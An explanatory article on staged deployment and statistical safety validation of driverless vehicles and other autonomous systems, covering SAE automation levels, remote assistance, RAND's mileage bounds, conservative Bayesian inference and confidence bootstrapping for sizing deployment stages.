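# Staged deployment and validation of autonomous systems without a human fallback

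## What changes when no human can take over

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps. A developer starts with a few units in a small area, or with a few chosen users, watches what happens, and decides (sometimes with a regulator's consent) whether the record justifies a larger step. Validation means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers do both with many kinds of products, but the work is harder when nobody present can take over if the system fails, as with a driverless taxi, a drone far from its operator, medical software that diagnoses patients without a doctor, or an AI agent that works through a long task unattended.

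Most of the vocabulary comes from cars, and much of it from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016. Companies use its distinctions when they explain what their cars can do and who is responsible for what.

### The driving task

J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, noticing objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to others with lights and horn. The task excludes strategic decisions about whether to go, where and by what route. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole dynamic driving task within stated conditions.

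Driver assistance does only part of the driving task. A car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control may steer and brake for an hour on a motorway, but the person at the wheel still has to watch the road and deal with whatever these features miss. This combination is Level 2 on the standard's scale of 0 to 5. At Level 3, an ADS does the whole driving task, but a person must stay ready to take over on request, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. That person is a human fallback, meaning someone who has to take over in time to prevent harm when the system fails.

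At Level 4, there is no human fallback. Within its operating conditions, the automated driving system (ADS) must handle its own failures, and everyone on board is a passenger. Level 5 has no limits on operating conditions, so it has little bearing on staged launches, which are defined by those limits.

An SAE level describes what the manufacturer intends the system to do. In SAE International's example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classified as the fallback. Likewise, a Level 4 car under test remains Level 4 with a test driver at the wheel. The level therefore doesn't measure safety or prove that the car could drive without a human today.

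The stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the area, roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic in which the system's designers mean it to work. Two Level 4 vehicles may have very little in common because their ODDs can differ so much. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along prescribed roads.

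When the ADS has a serious failure or is about to leave its ODD, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, or in its lane. Both require an ADS that still works. If the main and backup power both fail, the only option left under J3016 is a "failure mitigation strategy", in which another part of the vehicle stops it wherever it is.

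Stopping does not always make a car safe. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses, first responders had to step in, either to contact remote help or to disable the self-driving functions by hand. A driver can move a car that has stopped in an awkward place, but an empty car may stay there until somebody arrives.

### What a safety driver prevents, and hides

Test programmes usually begin with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who constantly watches the road and the system and takes control when something looks wrong. A safety monitor does a similar job from another seat and may have fewer controls within reach. Because these employees can intervene, many of immature software's mistakes end in a takeover instead of a crash.

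Crash rates recorded with a safety driver on board understate how often the ADS would crash alone. If λ is the rate at which the ADS would crash alone, and c is the share of those crashes that the driver prevents, the test log shows crashes at the rate λ(1 − c). Suppose, hypothetically, that the log contains one crash in a million miles. If the driver prevents 90 per cent of crashes, the ADS alone would crash about once in 100,000 miles. At 99 per cent it would crash once in 10,000 miles, and at 99.9 per cent once in 1,000. The log shows the same crash rate in all three cases, so nobody can calculate λ from it without knowing c.

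Counting takeovers does not solve this problem, because cautious drivers often take over when nothing bad would have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to separate these false alarms from near-disasters by simulation. Engineers take the recorded behaviour of the car and everyone around it up to the takeover, then simulate the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened. If the simulated car hits something, they count the takeover as having likely prevented a crash.

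A simulation that starts from a real situation is much more realistic than an invented scenario. But the critical seconds are still simulated, so the result depends on a guess about what the cyclist or the oncoming driver would have done next, and on the simulated brakes behaving like the real ones. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo stated that neither simulation alone nor driving alone gives enough information to decide confidently that a system is ready.

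Removing the driver changes both the risk and the evidence. Errors that a person would have caught now go uncorrected and can harm passengers and people in the street. The outcomes, however, now show how the system performs without human correction. This new record starts nearly from zero, because supervised miles can't be counted as unsupervised ones. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. It covers Waymo's safety argument for "rider-only" service, with no human driver or safety monitor in the car, and leaves testing with specialists on board to a separate publication.

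Somebody has to accept the risk of unsupervised driving before the most direct evidence about it is available. This is the main reason to make the first unsupervised stage small.

### Help from a distance

People can still support a vehicle remotely when no one is in the driver's seat. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, call remote operation a bridging technology because a driverless service will sometimes reach the limits of its ODD mid-trip, and a remote person can help it get past them. Remote operation roles differ greatly in what they allow that person to do.

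| Role | Where the person is | What the person does | Can the person prevent a sudden collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | At the wheel | Watches throughout; steers and brakes when needed | Yes, if alert |
| Safety monitor | In the vehicle, perhaps in another seat | Watches throughout; intervenes with the controls within reach | Sometimes |
| Remote driver | Usually at a distant workplace | Steers, accelerates and brakes in real time over a network | Only if already watching, over a fast and steady link |
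| Remote assistant | At a distant workplace | Answers a request from the vehicle with information or advice, while the ADS keeps driving | No |

Shi and colleagues also mention remote monitoring, which means only observing the data that a vehicle sends, and remote intervention, which is a single command, such as a safe stop or permission to set off again, with no steering. J3016 allows for a Level 3 vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat and a human fallback at a remote desk, so an empty seat alone proves little about who must act in an emergency.

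Letters that developers sent to US Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026 describe how remote assistance works in service. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck must stay safe even if no specialist answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicles do not need a real-time response from advisers to avoid a collision. Waymo reported that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds" of a request. The ADS keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the advice arrives.

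A remote adviser cannot serve as a fallback for a collision because responding takes seconds. Little of that delay comes from the network. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The rest is mostly the time a person takes to look at the scene and choose a reply. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so an adviser who takes that long cannot help if a child steps out 20 metres ahead. The adviser is also unlikely to be watching. Waymo has roughly 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, and they wait for requests instead of monitoring vehicles.

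A remote driver could in principle brake for the child, but only with a dependable connection. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) treats connectivity as part of a remote-driving system's ODD and gives a minimal risk manoeuvre as one response when the delay passes a set threshold. Among the developers who wrote to Markey, Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

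J3016 defines remote assistance as help given when the ADS meets a situation that it "cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) objects that such a situation could already carry unreasonable risk. Developers in effect reply that the vehicle can always stop or pull over while it waits for help. That argument holds on a quiet street but is weaker on a fast road with no shoulder or in front of a fire engine.

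Advice can also be wrong. The developers maintain that their software rejects dangerous suggestions, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The board found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant supplied incorrect information. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and Markey is a critic of the industry's practice here, but the case shows that the ADS does not catch every piece of bad advice.

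Markey's office also asked seven developers how often their assistants step in, and none would disclose it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a clean driverless record depends on remote assistants. Favarò and colleagues sensibly argue that assessments should cover the whole service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance, and not just the driving software. But the service can change as it grows. Going from one assistant for every 43 cars to one for every 200 would change it, unless requests per mile fell proportionately. Waymo reports that requests per mile have been falling but gives no figures.

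### What a stage can limit

A developer or regulator who wants to keep an early stage small has several things to hold down:

- Area. A boundary on a map limits the variety of junctions, road layouts and local habits that the vehicle meets. It may reflect a permit or a business plan as much as a technical limit.
- Hours. Night service changes the light, the traffic and the people on the street.
- Weather. Rain or fog can arrive in the middle of a trip, so a fair-weather service also needs a plan for the cars that are already out.
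- Speed. A slower car stops in less distance and does less harm when it fails to stop.
- Fleet size. Fewer vehicles accumulate miles more slowly. Since a fleet commonly shares its software, a small one also limits how many cars can repeat the same mistake before anyone notices.
- Who may ride. Employees come before invited customers, and invited customers before the public. In late 2025, according to Jacobs, in *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected*, Zoox was giving free rides to select users in San Francisco and Las Vegas, while the Chinese company Pony.ai planned a service for airport staff in Hong Kong. Such limits do nothing for the pedestrian outside.
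- Who watches. The safety driver may give way to a monitor in another seat, and the monitor to remote assistants.

Adding cars on the same streets at the same hours mostly produces more of the same kind of mile, so the existing driving record applies fairly directly, but opening a snowy city produces miles of a kind that record may not contain at all. A company that doubles its fleet, adds a motorway and removes the monitor in the same month will struggle to work out which change was responsible when an accident happens, which may not be for some time.

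Exposure is the amount of operation over which failures are counted, measured in miles for cars, flight hours for drones, patients for medical software, and tasks for AI agents. Early stages have little exposure by design, so developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a driverless car, the top-level goal of the safety case is usually the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable.

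Whoever approves the next stage has to judge how much a small stage without a serious crash shows about one ten or a hundred times as large. If the exposure is too small to show this, they also have to decide what other evidence to require.

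## How many miles would prove a driverless car safe: the RAND calculation

The obvious way to test whether a driverless car is safe is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far it would have to drive. Their best-known answer is 275 million miles without a death. Later researchers still compare their own methods with that figure, although it is a minimum and rests on generous assumptions.

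Human drivers cause few deaths per mile, so it takes a great many miles to show that a driverless car is as safe. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the time of the RAND calculation, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so a record of none was almost no evidence of safety.

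### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of causing a death in every mile, and that no mile affects any other. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)^n. If that number is very small and the car gets through anyway, a death rate as high as p starts to look implausible. The conventional threshold is 5 per cent:

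(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For tiny p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the highest failure rate compatible with n miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, this zero-failure bound is about 3/n failures per mile. A million miles without a death therefore rule out only death rates above three per million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

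"95 per cent confidence" means that a car with a death rate of p or worse would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the car is safe. The level is a convention, and it strongly affects the required distance. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent when it tests components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. At 99 per cent it would be 422 million.

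Safe cars would also often fail the test. Over 275 million miles, a car as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average, so it would pass only 5 per cent of the time. A car with half the human death rate would pass 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four.

### Why crashes can be tested early

Since n is 3/p, more common events take fewer miles to test. The same hundred cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take two months. For reported crashes, the distance is 1.6 million miles, or one month. A small early stage can therefore provide evidence about crashes and injuries but almost none about deaths.

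Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, suggested that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. On his reading of RAND's graph, a test based on crashes would need about a million miles, or a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each.

Deaths can be inferred from crash counts only if the automated driving system (ADS) has roughly the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and it may not. A car that avoids most parking scrapes but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing would have a low crash count, but its crashes could be more deadly on average because pedestrians aren't protected by airbags.

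Google's fleet had already been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries, so it could not pass a test that allows none. Seven of the crashes were too minor to require a report to the authorities, but a developer whose cars have driven many miles needs a method that can account for failures.

### When failures are allowed

Kalra and Paddock then calculated how many miles it takes to estimate a failure rate to within 20 per cent. If a fleet has x failures, chance makes that count vary by about √x, so the relative error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96/√x. An error of 20 per cent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² failures, which is 96. At human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

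Showing that the car is better than people takes longer still. Let h be the human death rate and λ the car's true rate. The distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 limits to 5 per cent the risk of declaring a car better when it is only equal. The 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20 per cent safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles. Stopping at 5 billion would leave only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because the gap h − λ is squared, small improvements are impractical to demonstrate, and a 5 per cent improvement needs 215 billion miles.

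| Miles needed, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, with no failures, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20 per cent improvement, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

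The RAND report stresses that these are best-case figures. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, but it is an estimate and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so improvements in cars and roads would keep lowering the benchmark during a test programme lasting decades. Perhaps 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes also go unreported. And the human figure covers every vehicle on every kind of road, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average. A robotaxi service confined to a few cities needs its own benchmark, and the same formulas would then give a different number of miles.

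The 12.5 years, by contrast, depend entirely on the size of the fleet. In 2016 nobody was known to have a hundred driverless cars. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". But 10,000 cars on public roads are a deployment. The evidence would come in after the decision that it was supposed to inform. (Waymo has since driven about 271 million driverless miles, and it got there by running a service.)

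### An older result about software

Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, calls the RAND finding "not news" and cites his 1993 paper with Bev Littlewood on validating software that must almost never fail. The general result is that operating a system for a given period, however carefully, cannot by itself justify confidence in a much longer period of future operation. Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical real-time software the same year.

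Outside road transport, the testing requirement is even larger. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, a familiar target in aviation, the 3/p rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours of testing. Running continuously, one machine would need about 340,000 years to complete them, and a thousand machines would need about 340 years.

If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and gives every value equal weight, then after n clean miles the probability that the next m miles will also be clean is n/(n + m). A million clean miles thus give an even chance of another clean million, and a 1 per cent chance of 99 million more. A clean record therefore supports a forecast over about the same distance, and to claim more, the assessor has to use something known before the driving began.

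### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics is the standard way to combine evidence from design, verification and simulation with test results. The assessor uses that evidence to write down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. The method is weak when there are few or no failures, because the answer then depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior. Engineers seldom have grounds for an exact shape, and they tend to pick a convenient curve, which amounts to claiming knowledge they don't have.

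Conservative Bayesian inference does not require assessors to specify a full prior. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor mainly has to supply a probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that probability, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after the test.

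For a clean record, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. With probability θ the car's rate is exactly ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. Otherwise the rate is a hair above p, the limit to be demonstrated, because a car that is only just unacceptable is the hardest kind to expose. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

and setting this to 95 per cent yields

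n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human death rate and the goal, ε, is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is 50 per cent sure needs 273 million, close to RAND's figure, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

It is worth looking at how little the 69 million miles contribute. They move the assessor from 90 per cent to 95 per cent, or from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who began at 95 per cent would not need to drive at all. The saving comes from the prior, and the driving adds a modest amount of confirmation. (The two kinds of 95 per cent also differ in meaning, since the Bayesian one really is a probability that the rate is low enough.)

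A single death removes this saving. It raises the distance required by the standard method from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and the distance required by the conservative method, with the same 90 per cent prior, from 69 million to roughly 1.6 billion. The conservative figure rises so sharply because the least favourable prior changes after a death. Under the new prior, a good car would have the lowest death rate thought possible (Zhao and colleagues use one in 10^15 miles), so it would be very unlikely to have a death on its record.

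The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify being 90 per cent sure, before serious road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. To justify that confidence, Zhao and colleagues mainly suggest a separate safety subsystem that does something simple, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, and uses no machine learning. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods, as they do for the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Simulation and experience with similar products could provide further support.

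This is the right sort of evidence, but it's doubtful that it reaches 90 per cent for a car in city traffic. A subsystem that stops the car has to recognise when to stop, and developers turned to machine learning because of recognition problems such as spotting a cyclist behind a van. Strigini argues that a simple monitor may well be free of systematic misses, but that this gets less likely as the surroundings get more complex, partly because designers have to trade misses against false alarms. The monitor's value also depends on which dangerous situations the main software gets into, and a stopped car may be in the way. Zhao and colleagues call the problem of supporting strong enough priors unsolved, and in 2021 Strigini described the necessary claims as "not commonly believable as of now".

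### What has to be true of the miles

Both calculations treat road miles like tosses of one unchanging coin. Real test miles depart from this in several ways.

Developers update a driverless car's software all the time, and strictly speaking every update restarts the count of miles from zero. Nobody thinks the earlier miles become worthless, but how much they still count needs a separate argument, and a trend in past failures can't supply it. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from past failures and fixes, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements (the occasions on which a test driver took over). After some correction, most of the models forecast a similar distance to the next disengagement, around 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But even a model with an excellent past record can't show that the latest update is safe. If that update made the car far more dangerous,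 the forecast would look just as good until the next failure.

The test roads may also lack conditions that the car will meet in use. Suppose that 1 per cent of the intended driving is on snow, that the test programme included none, and that the car is 200 times as deadly per mile on snow as elsewhere. Its overall death rate would be about three times the rate measured in the test, and no number of additional snow-free miles would reveal the difference.

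The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they can cluster, for instance when a sudden change in conditions leads a car into one mistake after another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to an assessor who doubts independence. In one of its examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35 per cent probability that successive results are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

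This is because a perfect record may mean that the software is excellent, or that the tests were too easy or the people checking the results missed failures. More clean tests of the same kind don't rule out these last two explanations. They can even make them more likely, since very good but imperfect software should eventually fail. Confidence in the software can therefore rise at first and later fall, even if no failures are recorded. A few isolated failures can increase confidence because they show that the tests can reveal failures.

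A car with a goal of one death in ten billion miles would have to drive billions of miles before a marked fall of this kind, so the fall is of little practical concern for now. The ceiling on confidence matters more. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure of the car beforehand and sees a 5 per cent chance that the miles are correlated, the guaranteed confidence stays below 95 per cent however far the car drives. That much doubt doesn't seem excessive for a fleet that keeps driving the same streets in good weather.

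Finally, the calculation depends on failures being recorded correctly. If a log captures only half of them, n miles with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate per mile, instead of 3/n. A subtler problem is a log that captures every failure but not its type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

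They found that distinguishing the two failure types makes no difference while the monitor has no failures, but a very large difference after a single one. To bring the assessor back to 95 per cent confidence after that failure, an analysis that distinguished the types required, in one case, about a thousand times as many further clean decisions as an analysis of the bare count. If the assessor could not rule out that good monitors never make one of the two errors, no number of clean decisions would be enough after an error of that type. This is because, if good monitors never make that error, a monitor that has made it must be bad.

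A conservative method's guarantee covers only the data and the model that the assessor used, so a cautious analysis of coarse data can still be dangerously optimistic. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the analysis for every possible split of the failures into types and keeping the lowest confidence. Their figures are worst cases over all admissible priors, and they count a monitor's decisions, which nobody has yet converted into miles or crashes. The thousandfold gap therefore doesn't estimate how much more dangerous a real car is, but it is still a strong reason to log the type of each failure from the first day, since reconstructing it afterwards may be impossible.

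RAND advised supplementing road testing with simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies. Nine years later, in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known ways of reducing test mileage for assisted and automated driving. They found that every method had gaps in its argument or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Strigini instead proposes a narrower safety claim, which covers only how likely a mishap is during the next limited stretch of operation.

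## How large the next stage may be: confidence bootstrapping

A claim about the next stretch of operation can also limit how long that stretch may be. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this idea to calculate how much a driverless fleet may operate at each stage. Some initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation, and if nothing goes wrong, the added confidence justifies a larger amount. Developers already expand this way, but they judge the size of each stage by intuition.

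The mishap can be a death, a serious crash or any other event the assessor chooses, as long as the self-driving function caused it. Crashes caused by a burst tyre or another driver's extreme recklessness don't count.

### The confidence horizon

The assessor has to supply one number, P, the prior probability that the system will never cause a mishap however long it runs. Otherwise, with probability 1 − P, it contains a fault that causes a mishap with some unknown probability q in each unit of operation (a mile, say, or a trip). A faulty system gets through n units cleanly with probability (1 − q)^n. After n clean units, Bayes' rule therefore gives the probability of m more as

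[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so the method follows conservative Bayesian inference and uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. Writing x for (1 − q)^n, the guaranteed probability is the minimum, over all x from 0 to 1, of

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+m/n)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

With P = 0.9 and m = n, the minimum is at x ≈ 0.49, so the worst case is a fault that had about an even chance of staying hidden so far. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause one in the next stage.

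| New exposure, as a multiple of the clean record | Guaranteed chance of no mishap, P = 0.9 | Guaranteed chance of no mishap, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| No limit | 90% | 50% |

The formula depends on past and new exposure only through their ratio, m/n, so a stage's worst-case risk is higher the larger the stage is compared with past exposure. Another thousand miles after a thousand clean ones carries the same worst-case risk, 2.6 per cent, as another million after a million clean ones.

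The table also shows how much the guarantee depends on the prior. An assessor with P = 0.9 starts from a guaranteed 90 per cent, so the clean record can add at most ten points.

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the probability of a mishap stays under an accepted limit. Bishop and colleagues express it as k times the past clean exposure. For a limit of 5 per cent, k is 5 if P is 0.92, 3 if P is 0.9, 1 if P is 0.82, and only 0.2 if P is 0.5. (Their text also gives "about 5" for P = 0.9, but the formula yields only 94 per cent there.)

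Suppose a company has run 20 driverless cars for six months, each covering 4,000 miles a month, for a total of 480,000 miles without a mishap. If P is 0.9 and the regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a mishap in the next stage, the horizon is 1.44 million miles. The same 20 cars would take 18 months to drive that far, 60 cars would take six months, and 200 cars would take about eight weeks. A regulator who accepted only a 2.6 per cent chance could allow another 480,000 miles, which 200 cars would cover in 18 days.

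If the larger stage also goes well, the record is 1.92 million miles and the next horizon is 5.76 million. The record can quadruple with each clean stage, so four of them could take it from under half a million miles to more than 120 million. The chance of any mishap over the whole life of the fleet cannot exceed 1 − P, so the risks of the stages do not just add up.

The calculation is of little use for the first stage. With no clean record, the guaranteed probability is P, so an assessor with P = 0.9 cannot guarantee 95 per cent for even a single mile. In one of the paper's examples, a decision-maker who is 80 per cent sure of the car and accepts a 10 per cent risk runs one test car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. The fleet has then driven for 13 vehicle-months, and the nine cars may continue for another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 calendar months. But the guarantee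 for the first month is no better than 80 per cent, so the developer has to make that month's risk tolerable by other means, such as low speeds or a nearly empty site.

### From miles to months

A horizon in miles is awkward for a regulator who reviews a permit once a year, but miles convert easily to time when the fleet stays the same size. If k is 5, two clean months cover the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot.

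A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If new cars join at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time, so

(t_past + t_horizon)² = (k + 1) × t_past²

and therefore

t_horizon = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t_past

With k = 5, a year of clean operation now covers about 17 more months instead of five years. With k = 3, it covers exactly one more year. The formula does not depend on how fast cars join, as long as the rate stays constant. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer quadruples its output after five years. The horizon immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and does not recover until year eight.

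The drop can be much sharper at the end of a pilot. Bishop and colleagues imagine five autonomous vehicles, of a type that might work in a mine, running for 24 months without a mishap. With k = 5, those five vehicles alone could continue for another ten years. If the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. The operator has until the end of that horizon to notice trouble, or to collect enough further evidence, before the accepted risk is used up.

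### Where the arithmetic stops working

The method works best when P can plausibly be high. Bishop and colleagues think this is possible for a mining truck or a factory crane, where a simple, well-verified safety monitor may be able to catch every dangerous situation. Past failures are a reason for caution even in these cases. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

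Nobody can seriously claim a large probability that a car in city traffic will never have a mishap, but an assessor can claim to be, say, 90 per cent sure that its mishap rate is below some very small value. If that value is a hundredth of the human death rate, it adds only about a 1 per cent chance of a death over 100 million miles, and the simpler formula remains a fair approximation for shorter distances. Over longer distances, this value limits how good the forecast can be, even if the fleet has driven billions of miles without a mishap. To improve the forecast further, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as more extensive simulation or verification, that supports a lower value.

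A single mishap invalidates the calculation, because it proves that the system has faults. This is reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident within the first 100,000 is alarming. But a car that exactly meets that target has a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres, and an even chance by 70 million. A large fleet of acceptable cars will therefore have accidents, and Bishop and colleagues leave to future research the stage when some have happened but too few to calculate a rate. Counting only deaths as mishaps postpones the problem, but the forecast then doesn't cover injuries.

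Like the mileage calculations, the method assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones. Bishop and colleagues accept that these conditions rarely hold for today's mass-market cars, except over short periods between software updates.

### Other ways to decide how far to go

The idea of bootstrapping came partly from aviation, where a catastrophic failure should not occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That may mean 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest how certification can make sense despite that gap. Certifiers initially need confidence only for, say, the first six months and the few aircraft that will be flying by then. Six months later,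 the fleet is larger, but certifiers also have a longer operating record to draw on.

For example, after a thousand test flights, 20 aircraft each flying twice a day would make 7,200 flights in the first 180 days, about seven times the number of test flights. If the fleet then grew to 60 aircraft, it would make 21,600 flights in the next 180 days, only 2.6 times the 8,200 already flown. The worst-case risk for the half-year would therefore fall even though the fleet had tripled.

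This is a reconstruction of what certifiers might implicitly believe, since Western aviation regulators do not ask for a probabilistic argument about design faults in software. They ask for proof of good practice, which for the most critical software means meeting 71 objectives. Rushby and colleagues proposed testing their theory by asking certifiers how many of a hundred systems that had met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a related fault, or by counting such failures in service. Either method would base P on experience. Developers of driverless cars have no comparable population of older systems whose failures they could count.

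*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats stage size as a decision for a manufacturer that wants approval and must choose each quarter how much to test. The manufacturer receives a reward, weighted η, once the evidence makes it sufficiently probable that the rate of hazardous events is below the regulator's threshold, and a penalty of 1 − η for every hazardous event along the way. The model represents the current belief about the rate as a two-parameter gamma distribution, whose mean after K events in N tests is K/N. A computer works backwards from the last quarter to find the best number of tests for every combination of K and N.

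For a manufacturer looking only one quarter ahead, the best number of tests cannot exceed

[η / (1 − η)] × (N / K)

If η is 0.9 and the record shows two events in ten tests, the next stage can have at most 45 tests. In a larger stage, the expected loss from further events would outweigh the benefit of even certain approval.

Unlike confidence bootstrapping, this model can handle a record with failures in it, and it makes the trade-off between information and harm explicit. But its gamma curve is the sort of convenient prior that conservative methods were designed to avoid. Another weakness is that η reflects the manufacturer's priorities, although other road users bear much of the harm. Only the regulator's threshold accounts for their interests. Morton and colleagues note that a stopping rule based on the probability of no failures in the next stretch, much like Bishop and colleagues' criterion,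 would be more cautious and fit into the same model.

These calculations don't cover how a company earns confidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, start from the same circular problem, that only large-scale operation can show whether large-scale operation is safe. They propose that a developer may deploy when it has good grounds to expect acceptable safety, even if that expectation is still very uncertain, as long as it meets four conditions. It must have tested as far as is practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, committed to learning from operation, and built a strong safety culture.

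They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with an unusually large test programme: 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked by 10 million miles of road testing. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the recorded data, and a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the road test. There may be a great many kinds of such events, and together they could be common enough to spoil the safety record.

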